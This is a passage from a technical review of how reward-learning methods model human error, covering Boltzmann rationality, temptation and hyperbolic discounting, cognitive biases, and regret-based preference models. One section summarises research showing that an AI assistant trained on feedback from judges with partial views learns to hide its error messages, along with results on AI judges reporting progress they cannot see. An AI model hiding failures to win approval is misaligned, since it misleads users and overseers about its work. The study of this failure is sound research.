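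Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners to work with each model of a human player, then paired them with a simulated player that imitated real people. Partners trained with the policy distribution scored higher than those trained with the Boltzmann rule on all three layouts. Letting partners remember what the other player had done earlier in the game made little difference, though it should have helped if the benefit came from adapting to each player's habits. They suggest that partners with memory may simply be harder to train. Alternatively, the benefit may have come from practising with a wide variety of imperfect players.

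The reward was known in all of these experiments. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model which cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known will not recover the right reward when it is unknown. They expect their model to improve reward inference but left testing this to later work. Their argument is good evidence against the Boltzmann rule in Overcooked but weaker evidence for their own model, because a flexible model of habits can explain a repeated choice as a habit when it is a preference. Both models also assume that people usually come close to the best policy.

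There is some direct evidence that reward inference improves when the model treats a person's mistakes as linked. Cundy and Filan assume that people choose among familiar multi-step plans as well as single actions. Someone crossing a city may consider only walking or taking a taxi, and never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, so an observer should not conclude from the taxi ride that they enjoy taxis. In a simulated taxi grid, the driver knew a few useful but imperfect routes and could enter up to five squares without penalty. The observer had to identify these squares from five journeys. Standard Bayesian IRL failed, but a version that allowed for the driver's familiar routes remained accurate. It also predicted people's goals much better in Wikispeedia, a game in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another until they reach a target. This approach can be difficult to use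 because the same actions can come from many combinations of plans, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

### How much detail can a human model afford?

LESS and the policy distribution each relax one assumption. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022), Lindner and El-Assady propose a broader change, arguing that models of human feedback must be personal, contextual and dynamic. A model should depend on who is giving the feedback, because a novice may be unable to demonstrate a task but able to judge someone else's attempt. It should depend on the setting, because a doctor may check an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. It should also change over time, because people learn, tire and lose interest. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly outlines a model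 with many people, each of whose feedback varies with the context.

Lindner and El-Assady set out 18 research questions, such as which personality traits affect feedback and whether those traits can be measured, but do not offer a model. They also criticise B-Pref, a benchmark that simulates mistakes such as giving too much weight to recent events, because it draws on neither research into cognitive biases nor data from real people.

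They concede the main opposing argument, that simple models make learning tractable. Laidlaw and Dragan explain that a model based on a simple reward function needs little data and often still works in a new environment, while a model that imitates people needs many recordings from the environment where it will be used and may fail elsewhere. A very flexible reward function has the same problems as imitation, because the method then becomes equivalent to it.

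The Overcooked results suggest that some of the added realism requires little data. The policy distribution adapted to individual players within three minutes, with no earlier human data, so it was personal in a limited sense. But it was not dynamic, because it assumed that each player kept to one policy throughout, which is false of anyone who improves with practice. Allowing for change would require more data. If Ana switches to the park path in November, she may be too tired for the longer walk, or she may have stopped liking bread. A model that allows for both explanations needs more evidence than her route home to tell them apart.

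## How are known human biases written into the model?

Many human errors have a known direction, which neither the Boltzmann rule nor the policy distribution accounts for. People choose a small reward now over a bigger one later, are too optimistic, and stop planning after a few steps. A designer who knows about such a bias can write it into the human model.

In 2016, Evans and colleagues built two common errors into a model of human choice: giving in to temptation and acting on a false belief. One example is a smoker who wants to quit but smokes every day. A model that treats the smoking as a slightly noisy choice will predict the smoker's behavior very well but still be wrong about what the smoker values.

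### A walk past the doughnuts

One model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting, a standard account in psychology and economics. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and steps of one day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts as $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, which counts as $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which counts as $3.23. They therefore plan to wait for the larger sum, but on day 30 they change their mind and take the $100.

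What such a person does next depends on whether they see this coming. A *naive* planner expects to keep today's ranking of the options, while a *sophisticated* planner predicts the change of mind. Evans and colleagues write the value of action a in state s, at a delay of d steps, as

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

where U is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the person's next action. The naive planner predicts a′ as if the choice would still be d + 1 steps away when it arrives. The sophisticated planner predicts it with a delay of zero, which is how the choice will look at the time. Both then act on these values by the Boltzmann rule.

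In their main example, Alice and Beth are looking for lunch in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a Donut Store, D1 and D2. Alice takes the shortest route towards the cafe, which passes D2, but eats at D2 instead. This is odd whatever she likes, because she could have continued to the cafe if she preferred it, and D1 was closer if she wanted a doughnut. Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids D2.

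Temptation can produce both walks, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a doughnut is worth 8 on arrival and −6 a step later, while a cafe lunch is worth 2 on arrival and 6 a step later. The totals are 2 and 8, so both women would be better off at the cafe. Suppose also that k = 1 and that D1 is 4 steps from the start, D2 is 5, and the cafe is 7 by the short route or 8 by the long one.

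| Where she is | Value of the nearest doughnut | Value of the cafe |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.60 | 0.92 (short route) or 0.82 (long route) |
| One step from D2 | 2.00 | 1.70 |

Alice is naive. She leaves for the cafe expecting to get there, and gives in outside D2. Beth is sophisticated and knows she would give in to a doughnut on the short route, so she takes the long one. With the other numbers fixed and no noise, this explanation works only if the later benefit of the cafe lunch is between about 3.2 and 7.5. Below that range, Alice would have gone straight to D1, and above it, she would have walked past D2.

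Temptation is only one explanation of each walk, and the others imply different tastes.

| Walk | Possible explanation | What she likes best |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's | She gave in to temptation | The cafe |
| Alice's | She didn't know that D1 was open | Doughnuts |
| Alice's | D2 makes better doughnuts than D1 | D2's doughnuts |
| Beth's | She was avoiding temptation | The cafe |
| Beth's | She thought the noodle shop was open, but it was shut | Noodles |

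Evans and colleagues give the observer a joint prior over the person's rewards, beliefs, discount rate, type of planner and amount of noise. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to compare the explanations. An observer who allows only for noise, and assumes that both women know the area and that the two branches are equally good, must attribute both walks to random error.

The researchers then compared the model's explanations with people's. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had gone to the cafe twice before. They rated temptation the most plausible explanation of Alice's walk and avoiding temptation the most plausible explanation of Beth's. In another, 71 people saw one of the walks without this background and wrote their own explanations. The people and the model agreed on the three most likely explanations of each walk, and both ranked false beliefs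 and plain preferences above temptation. Temptation ranks lower in the model because it fits only a narrow range of rewards.

In the last experiment, 50 people saw the same person have lunch three times, twice at a Donut Store and once at the cafe by Beth's route. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the cafe, and 27 of the 50 judges (54%) agreed, which is not statistically different from chance. Still, a judge who only counted lunches would have chosen the Donut Store. The experiments show that people allow for temptation and ignorance when they judge others, but they could be wrong to do so. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

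### Wrong physics, risk and short plans

Ana's trips to a bakery that had already shut came from a false belief about a single fact. People can also be wrong about how the world responds to their actions, like a driver who brakes too late on ice. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that such a person follows the soft policy for the world as they imagine it. The method first finds the beliefs that make the person's actions most probable across several tasks with known rewards, then uses these beliefs to interpret behaviour in new tasks. A single task would not be enough, because the belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain anything the person did.

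The researchers tested this with twelve people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, apparently because they underestimated gravity, and the beliefs fitted to their play described a slower game than the real one. The researchers then added a program that worked out from each key press where the player expected the craft to go, and steered it there. Players landed successfully more often with this help, but the program also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which may have made landing easier regardless of what the players believed.

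Reddy and colleagues used only simulated people in a grid, not the game, to test whether the method can infer what people want. An observer that accounted for the simulated people's false beliefs recovered their rewards, while one that ignored those beliefs did not. Estimating rewards and beliefs together, without any tasks with known rewards, worked much worse.

Other models account for attitudes to risk. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example that people tend to choose a certain $100 over an 80% chance of $130, even though the gamble is worth $104 on average. Kwon and colleagues gave robots a model of humans based on cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people distort gains, losses and probabilities and comes from behavioural economics. In their user studies, it predicted people's suboptimal choices better than a noisily rational model.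 Majumdar and colleagues had brought risk into IRL in 2017 using coherent risk measures, one of which judges a gamble by the average of its worst outcomes. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) continues that work, and *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) combines such measures with a value function from prospect theory.

People may also make mistakes because planning is hard. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models a person who searches for a plan with limited effort, carries out part of it and then plans again. An observer using this model can infer a goal even from a failed attempt. For example, a model of noisy actions has trouble explaining such a serious mistake as locking one's only key inside a cupboard, but this model can explain it as a failure to plan far enough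 ahead.

### One equation, many biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, bring many of these models into a single scheme. They start from the Bellman equation of ordinary planning, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow it:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′))

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Each bias alters one part of the equation.

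| Part altered | Bias | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Boltzmann noise | The person sometimes picks a worse action |
| Transitions | Illusion of control | Likely outcomes seem more certain than they are |
| Transitions | Optimism or pessimism | Good or bad outcomes seem too likely |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Large gains and losses count for less than their full size, and losses may outweigh gains |
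| Sum | Extremal bias | The most intense moment counts instead of the total |
| Discount | Myopia or hyperbolic discounting | Later rewards count for too little |

For optimism, they replace the true probabilities with

P_ω(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × exp(ω × (r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)))

Good outcomes seem likelier than they are when ω is positive and less likely when it is negative. Ana's bus comes immediately one time in ten, for a total of −2, and is otherwise late, for a total of −20. With ω = 0.2, she believes it will come immediately eight times in ten. Waiting then seems worth about −5.6, which is better than −10 for the park path, although it is really worth −18.2. The trajectory version of the Boltzmann rule contains this bias, with ω equal to β.

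For prospect bias, they replace each reward r with

f(r) = log(1 + r) for gains, and −c × log(1 + |r|) for losses

where a larger c means a stronger aversion to losses. Applied to Kwon and colleagues' example, this makes the certain $100 worth 4.62 and the gamble worth 3.90, so the person takes the $100. But a perfectly rational person whose reward really was f(r) would solve exactly the same equation. Someone who gets less out of each extra dollar is not making a mistake by refusing the gamble. Their choices look the same as those of a biased person, so the designer has to decide whether f belongs to the error or to the reward.

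Chan and colleagues' formula for hyperbolic discounting also cannot describe someone like Alice, who sets out for the cafe and gives in on the way. It drops γ and divides r + V(s′) by 1 + kV(s′). If the only reward is R, collected after n further steps, this gives V = R/(1 + nkR). The curve is hyperbolic, but 1/V is 1/R + nk, so adding the same delay to two options never changes which one has the higher value. Evans and colleagues designed their formula, also called hyperbolic discounting, to produce Alice's change of mind.

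### Learning more from biased people

Chan and colleagues found that an observer can often learn more about a person's reward function when the person makes systematic mistakes than when they make none. They simulated the people because researchers can't give a volunteer a chosen bias or check the inferred reward against what the volunteer really wants. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards, each of which could take four values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The observer knew the person's bias exactly, watched up to 30 steps and updated by Bayes' rule. It was scored by log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability it finally gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. An observer that left all 64 candidates equally likely would score 4.16.

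When the observer saw 30 steps, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength that made inference more accurate than it was with a perfectly rational person. Optimism helped most. However, the researchers picked the best strength of each bias after seeing the results, and many other strengths made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. So the experiment shows that a known bias can help but not that it usually does.

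Results were similar in a five-by-five grid with a hole and two rewards of unknown size. In one case, a rational person always went the long way round the hole to the larger reward, whether the smaller one was worth 1 or nothing. A person who planned just five steps ahead went for the smaller reward only when it was worth 1, so an observer could infer its value from the path taken.

The same thing happened in a driving simulation with four settings for how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars at every setting, so the observer learned almost nothing about how much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed. The observer learned about as much from the three-step planners as from the answer to one yes-or-no question.

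Chan and colleagues explain this with mutual information:

I(reward; policy) = H(reward) − H(reward | policy)

H is entropy, which measures the observer's uncertainty about the reward. The first term is the uncertainty before seeing any behaviour, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the person's whole policy. If every candidate reward leads to the same policy, the two terms are equal and the observer learns nothing from the behaviour. If each candidate leads to a different policy, the second term is zero because the observer can tell from the policy which candidate is correct.

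If Ana chose perfectly, she would take the high street every evening whether a loaf was worth 5 or 14 to her, since either value outweighs the four extra minutes. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, she would stray into the park on 27 evenings in 100 if it was worth 5 and almost never if it was worth 14, so the frequency of her mistakes shows how much she wants bread. Chan and colleagues prove that, for any number of candidate rewards, there are problems of this kind in which perfect choice reveals nothing about the reward and Boltzmann-rational choice identifies it exactly.

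The proof assumes that the observer knows both β and the person's exact probability of slipping. An observer counting slips would need longer than Ana's lifetime to tell a loaf worth 14 from one worth 15. If the observer could change the length of the detour, it could also learn the loaf's value from a perfect chooser, by finding the length at which she stopped going.

### When watching does harm

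The observer in these experiments knew the person's bias. Chan and colleagues also tested an observer that assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, whatever the person's real bias. This assumption worsened reward inference by far more than the difference between any two correctly modelled biases. For some biases, this observer did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

In the grid, for example, a short-sighted person heads for the nearby reward because they never consider the distant one. An observer who assumes the person considered both concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one. That observer ends up confident and wrong, whereas one who had seen nothing would have remained uncertain.

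Some of the harm probably came from fixing β at such a high value, since fitting it helped with the myopic and extremal demonstrators in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments. Log loss also penalizes confident errors heavily, and a machine with a poor log loss may still act well. These results are therefore stronger evidence against an overconfident Boltzmann model than against a less confident one.

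Even when the observer assumed the right bias at the wrong strength, it often did better than with the Boltzmann model. It also did better when it confused two forms of myopia, treating a person who ignored everything beyond a few steps as one who discounted the future steeply, or the reverse.

### Changing foresight and changing tastes

Both forms of myopia keep a person's foresight fixed, but people plan further ahead in some situations than in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tries to capture this by training several policies that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps, then learning how to mix them in each situation. The method was applied to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking in a simulated car. In new episodes, it predicted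 the next action correctly 65% of the time for crossing and 72% for overtaking, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method with unlimited foresight.

The inferred reward changed much less than the predictions did. Rewards from the two methods had an average correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 between separate runs of the same method. A third method, which imitated people without inferring a reward, predicted actions better than both, at 69% and 79%. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that the reward inferred with a bias model matches what people want.

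Other people don't yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several film genres before finding that they enjoy thrillers most. If an observer assumes only that this viewer gets better with practice, so that their average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, it can do nearly as well as the viewer by recommending whatever they watched last. But it cannot learn how the other genres compare. A viewer who only ever watches thrillers may dislike everything else or may like all genres equally, and their choices don't show which.

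The observer can learn more if the viewer applies the Boltzmann rule to estimates that become accurate over time. Suppose β = 1 and the viewer's choices settle at 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% documentaries. Thrillers are then worth 0.69 more than comedies, and comedies 1.10 more than documentaries. The early experiments distort these figures, but they make up a shrinking share of the record. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero, and that it does so roughly as one over the square root of the number of choices if the viewer learns at that rate too. As in Ana's case, the method works only because the viewer keeps making mistakes and the observer knows β. It also doesn't account for curiosity, which is often why people pick an unfamiliar film.

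### Taste and error in language models

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) applies the same approach to three language models. The models played games in which they could keep money, share it, or protect an environmental resource. The reward function had weights for the player's own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality and the environment. Separate error parameters covered the precision β, discounting, the chance of looking only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat the last action, and the chance of choosing at random. The researchers fixed the total of the reward weights so that a change in the size of the reward could not offset a change in β.

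They also used 24 written personas to tell the language models what to care about, so that they could compare the inferred rewards with those instructions. Fitting preferences and errors together predicted new choices better than assuming near-perfect planning or assuming that the models had exactly the preferences in their instructions. The inferred weights broadly followed the instructions. But when the models were told to care only about the environment, the average inferred weight on it was 0.99 in a game about avoiding a shared loss and 0.42 in a game about a shared resource.

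The language models may have followed their instructions less closely in the resource game, or the assumed errors may describe that game badly. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not establish a unique split between preferences and errors. Their priors also favour careful planning, so when a strange choice could reflect either a preference or an error, the method tends to treat it as a preference.

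### Ten lunches

Writing a bias into the model replaces one assumption about error with another. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) offers a broader scheme than the Bellman one because it also covers people who form wrong beliefs from what they see. It states that an observer's findings depend on which planners the modeller chose.

Suppose Carl passes a doughnut shop and a cafe every day, and in ten days he buys seven doughnuts and three cafe lunches. A doughnut is worth either 1 more or 1 less to him than a cafe lunch. Two observers start with even odds on these two possibilities, and both use β = 1. One assumes no bias, and the other assumes that temptation adds 2 to the appeal of a doughnut at the moment of choice.

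| Assumed bias | Chance of a doughnut if he prefers doughnuts | Chance of a doughnut if he prefers the cafe | Conclusion after ten lunches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.27 | 55 to 1 that he prefers doughnuts |
| Temptation worth 2 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 29 to 1 that he prefers the cafe |

Carl would buy a doughnut 73% of the time under either observer's explanation, so the two explanations fit his lunches equally well. If the temptation is real, the first observer will keep bringing him doughnuts he would rather resist. If it isn't, the second will keep him from the lunch he likes, believing this is for his own good. If Carl keeps buying doughnuts at the same rate, both observers will become more certain of their explanations.

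Looking at lunches Carl orders the day before might settle the matter, because temptation should matter less then, while a real taste for doughnuts should still show up. Suppose he orders from the cafe in advance but still buys doughnuts on the day. Evans and colleagues would say that he prefers the cafe, because they define a person's preferences by values without any discount for delay. But the advance orders could be the mistake if Carl orders salads because he likes to think of himself as someone who eats them, and then doesn't enjoy them.

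## What are people judging when they compare two pieces of behaviour?

An observer who can't tell whether Carl's doughnuts or his salads are the mistake could show him recordings of two lunches and ask which he prefers. But the observer still needs to know what Carl is comparing. Under the Boltzmann rule, Carl is more likely to pick the recording with the higher score, and the designer has to decide what the score measures.

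### Adding up the reward

Most designers use the total reward during the clip, known as the partial return because a clip often shows only part of a task. With β = 1, the chance that someone prefers clip 1 is

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = logistic(total reward in clip 1 − total reward in clip 2)

Most work on learning from comparisons still assumes this, according to *SP3O* (2026). A recent example is *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which people compare clips of an agent moving past obstacles towards a goal.

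A clip's total reward leaves out where the behaviour is heading. Suppose Ana's household robot is bringing her soup. Each step has a reward of -1, or -2 on thick carpet, and handing over the soup has a reward of 20. The best route is two steps across the carpet and then two on bare floor, for a total of 14. Ana watches two clips that start from the same place. In one, the robot takes the two carpet steps. In the other, it takes two steps along a bare hall in the wrong direction, and will have to come back.

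Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose scoring each clip by its regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available:

regret = Σ (V(s) − Q(s, a))

Here V(s) is the Q-value of the best action in state s, so each term is the reward lost by taking that action instead of the best one. Lower regret is better. When each action has only one possible outcome, the sum equals V at the start of the clip, minus the reward during the clip, minus V at the end.

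| | Carpet clip | Hall clip |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during the clip | −4 | −2 |
| Best reward still available at the end | 18 | 12 |
| Regret | 14 − (−4) − 18 = 0 | 14 − (−2) − 12 = 4 |
| Chance that Ana prefers it, by summed reward | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Chance that Ana prefers it, by regret | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The two models also make different predictions when luck affects the outcome. Waiting for Ana's unreliable bus is worth 8.2 less on average than taking the park path, so it has a regret of 8.2 even on the rare day when the bus comes at once and she gets home early. Someone who adds up rewards will prefer a clip of that lucky wait to a clip of the park walk, while someone who judges by regret will prefer the walk. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can answer either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

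### Fifty people and a delivery van

To see which model fits real answers, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a van earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep, and pays for each move. They collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people, mostly between clips of three moves. The average log loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, while giving each clip a 50% chance would score 0.69. Even among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed.

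The difference in log loss is modest, and it comes from one game. The researchers also removed people who scored poorly on a test of the rules or who ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. But they designed the game so that the best move was usually hard to spot, which should have made regret a worse predictor of people's choices.

The choice of model mattered more when the researchers used the answers to learn a reward function. With small samples, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With large samples, both models did well, but the summed-reward model did so only because the researchers had collected an extra batch of comparisons to help it. Without that batch, it led to worse driving than moving the van at random.

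The soup example shows why the additional comparisons helped. Adding 3 to the reward of every step raises the total for both of Ana's clips by 6, so the summed-reward model still predicts the same answers from her. But the robot now earns 1 or 2 for every step it takes, so it does best by never delivering the soup. Ruling out this altered reward requires comparisons between clips of different lengths, such as those in which the task ends early.

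Knox and colleagues prove that regret does not have this problem. Given unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips, any reward function that fits regret-based answers has the same best policies as the true one. This is because a clip has zero regret only if every action in it is a best action, so the top-ranked clips show what to do in every state.

They also show that judgements based on summed reward can fail to reveal what someone should do when people never make mistakes. Suppose a gamble wins some amount or loses 10 with equal probability, and declining it is worth 0. Someone who compares summed reward without error ranks winning above declining and declining above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so their answers don't show whether the gamble is worth taking. Under the Boltzmann rule, the frequency of mistakes would reveal the size of the prize. Someone who compares regret without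 error prefers taking the gamble only if the prize is more than 10.

### Mistaking regret for reward

If people judge by regret, why has training that assumes they judge by summed reward worked so well? *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) shows that a machine trained on this mistaken assumption learns the optimal advantage, which is each action's regret with the sign reversed, and treats it as the reward.

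In the soup example, each carpet step then gets a reward of 0 and each step the wrong way down the hall gets −2. These rewards wrongly imply that Ana doesn't mind the carpet and dislikes the hall. The robot still brings the soup by the best route, without planning ahead, because the best action in any state scores 0 and every other action scores less. But the mistake matters if something changes, such as Ana moving her chair to the far end of the hall. The true rewards would still lead the robot to her, but the learned ones penalise it for going there.

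A learned advantage is also never exact. If the errors make the scores around some loop of actions add up to more than 0, a robot that maximises its total score will go round the loop forever. If every loop adds up to less than 0, the robot will try to finish the task even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues compared this robot with one that simply takes the highest-scoring action, in 1,080 simulated runs. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted which did better in 73 of those. Including clips that continue past the end of the task, where nothing further happens, brings the scores closer to the right level. Knox and colleagues warn against concluding that the summed-reward model is safe to use.

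In chatbot training a clip is usually a single answer. The summed-reward and regret models then lead to the same calculation, and differ only in whether the result is called a reward or an advantage. The choice between them would matter again when learning rewards for whole conversations. Some methods now use the regret model. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) learns a policy directly from comparisons assumed to reflect regret, without first learning a reward function. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) adopts that method and describes regret and summed reward as the two mainstream models. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an answer against better ones they imagine, and uses that idea to derive a training method for language models. *SP3O* proposes a model between the two, arguing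 that people watching a clip can guess what comes next without knowing the best possible behaviour.

### What the judge expects to happen next

The regret model assumes that people know the best action, which is doubtful for the tasks where they most need a machine's help. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, replace the best reward still available with whatever the judge *expects* after the clip, rightly or wrongly:

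score = total reward in the clip + expected reward afterwards

Suppose Ana wrongly believes that a door at the end of the hall opens next to her chair. She then expects another 19 after the hall clip, so that clip scores 17 and the carpet clip 14, and she prefers the hall clip 95% of the time. A machine that assumes regret and has correct information about the door can explain this only by inferring that she wants the robot in the hall, whereas one that uses Marklund and Van Roy's model can attribute the preference to her expectations. It can separate her expectations from her rewards most easily when two clips end in the same place, because the expectations then cancel.

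Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works in general if a reward function describes what the person wants, and if the person prefers whichever clip leads to the better imagined future. Any rewards and expectations that fit all the person's answers then contain a correct reward function, up to a constant. (The proof covers tasks that never end, where adding a constant to every reward changes nothing.) They also worked out when each model recovers what the person wants from unlimited data:

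| How the person judges | Machine assumes summed reward | Machine assumes regret | Machine assumes reward plus expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Reward plus expectations | No | No | Yes |

Their model does at least as well as the others in every row, but it needs a lot of data. In a test on a grid of 25 squares, it took about 15,000 comparisons to learn the reward function to within about a tenth of its range. It recovered the same rewards from two judges with the same goal, even though one wrongly believed that the robot could walk through a wall and come out on the opposite side. Both judges were simulations that followed the model exactly, so the case for the model is still theoretical.

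### Judging what you can't see

People can also be wrong about what happened *during* the clip. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study judges who see only part of the clip. They assume that such a judge forms beliefs about what happened, averages the total reward over those beliefs, and applies the Boltzmann rule to the averages.

In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose a failure with a visible error is worth −5 to the user, a hidden failure is worth −6, and not trying is worth 0. The user sees a log that doesn't mention the installation, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant failed and hid it, and a 90% chance that it never tried. This log then seems worth −0.6, so the user prefers it to the visible error 99% of the time, even when the assistant has hidden a failure, which is the worse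 result. An assistant trained on such answers learns to hide its errors. The preference would reverse only if the user thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 83%.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe the opposite fault, overjustification, in which a suspicious user teaches the assistant to produce long logs that prove its success but that the user would rather not read. They prove that if the policy that looks best isn't really the best, and the one that is really best doesn't look it, then the policy that looks best has at least one of these faults. (The proof assumes that what the judge sees follows with certainty from what happened.)

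Modelling the judge's beliefs helps but is not always enough. In four small simulated cases, ordinary training failed every time, while a method that knew the judge's exact beliefs found the best policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The method can fail because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. The user's answers therefore reveal only an average value for the two, and a reward function that assigns a high value to hiding errors can fit those answers perfectly. In practice, the designer would also have to find out what each judge believes, a problem that *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) addresses.

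Lang and colleagues suggest letting judges ask the AI what happened. But *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the judge makes mistakes during training that an AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs well enough will give the answer the judge believes, not the true one. Replacing people with AI judges does not remove the problem either. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) tested AI systems that score robots from camera images. When no camera showed the task, most of the systems that judged images in pairs still reported progress, and none could report that the evidence was insufficient. Knox and colleagues, by contrast, gave the people in their van experiment a "can't tell" button.

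### Teaching people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer instead of changing the model to suit them. Using the van game, they showed people each clip's summed reward or regret, trained them to work it out, or only reworded the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

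| Method | Target | People given the method | Answers moved towards the target? | Learned reward improved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | Summed reward | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the score | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | Yes |
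| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Summed reward | 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the score requires already knowing the reward, so only training and rewording are practical. Training had a clear effect in the original game, but the effect of training people on regret did not carry over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, and note that untrained people's answers were already fairly close to regret. The groups were small, and the researchers discarded 19 of 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the rewording experiment for poor understanding or inattention. They judged the last column by eye from performance curves. One of its entries shows an improvement even though the answers had not changed, so chance may explain some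 of the others.

An obvious objection is that this alters the evidence to fit the theory. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express what they want. Their experiments can't confirm this, because the researchers told everyone what to want. Suppose Ana also cares about the cat asleep on the carpet, which the machine's reward model leaves out. If she is untrained, the model will fit her answers badly, and the designer may notice from a low fitted β that something is missing. If she has learned to count only steps and carpet, the model will fit her answers well, and the data will not show that she cares about the cat.

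But no wording is neutral. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their answers because they knew they were training a machine. "Which path do you prefer?" also leaves each person to decide what to judge. Asking about outcomes or about decisions at least makes that explicit, and a designer can ask about both. In the bus example, Ana's answer about outcomes would show that she likes getting home early, and her answer about decisions would show that she doesn't think the chance of it is worth the wait.

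## Should a machine assume that people are trying to teach it?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to answer in the way a machine expected, but people also adapt to a learner without being asked. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. Someone making dinner does it as efficiently as they safely can. Someone teaching a beginner may wash their hands thoroughly where the beginner can see, to show that raw meat mustn't touch other food. An observer who mistakes the lesson for ordinary cooking could conclude that the cook likes washing their hands.

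### Walking on the grass

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses a simpler example. A robot knows that walking on the pavement in a park is fine, and it watches someone cross the park to learn whether walking on the grass is fine too. If the grass is off limits, the person takes the pavement. If the grass is fine, both routes are equally good, so someone who is just walking is equally likely to take either. Someone who wants to teach the robot takes the grass, because only that route shows that the grass is fine.

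Suppose the robot starts out undecided about whether the grass is fine to walk on, and the person takes the pavement. If the robot assumes the person is just walking, the probability that the grass is fine falls from 0.5 to 0.33. If it assumes the person is teaching, the probability falls to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were fine. Assuming that the person is teaching leads the robot to a stronger conclusion from the same walk, and that conclusion may be false if she wasn't teaching.

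Milli and Dragan define four roles, each building on the one before. Let d be a demonstration and r a reward function, with all reward functions equally likely at the start. The *literal human* pursues the reward by the Boltzmann rule:

H₀(d | r) ∝ exp(r(d))

The *literal robot* assumes a literal human and applies Bayes' rule:

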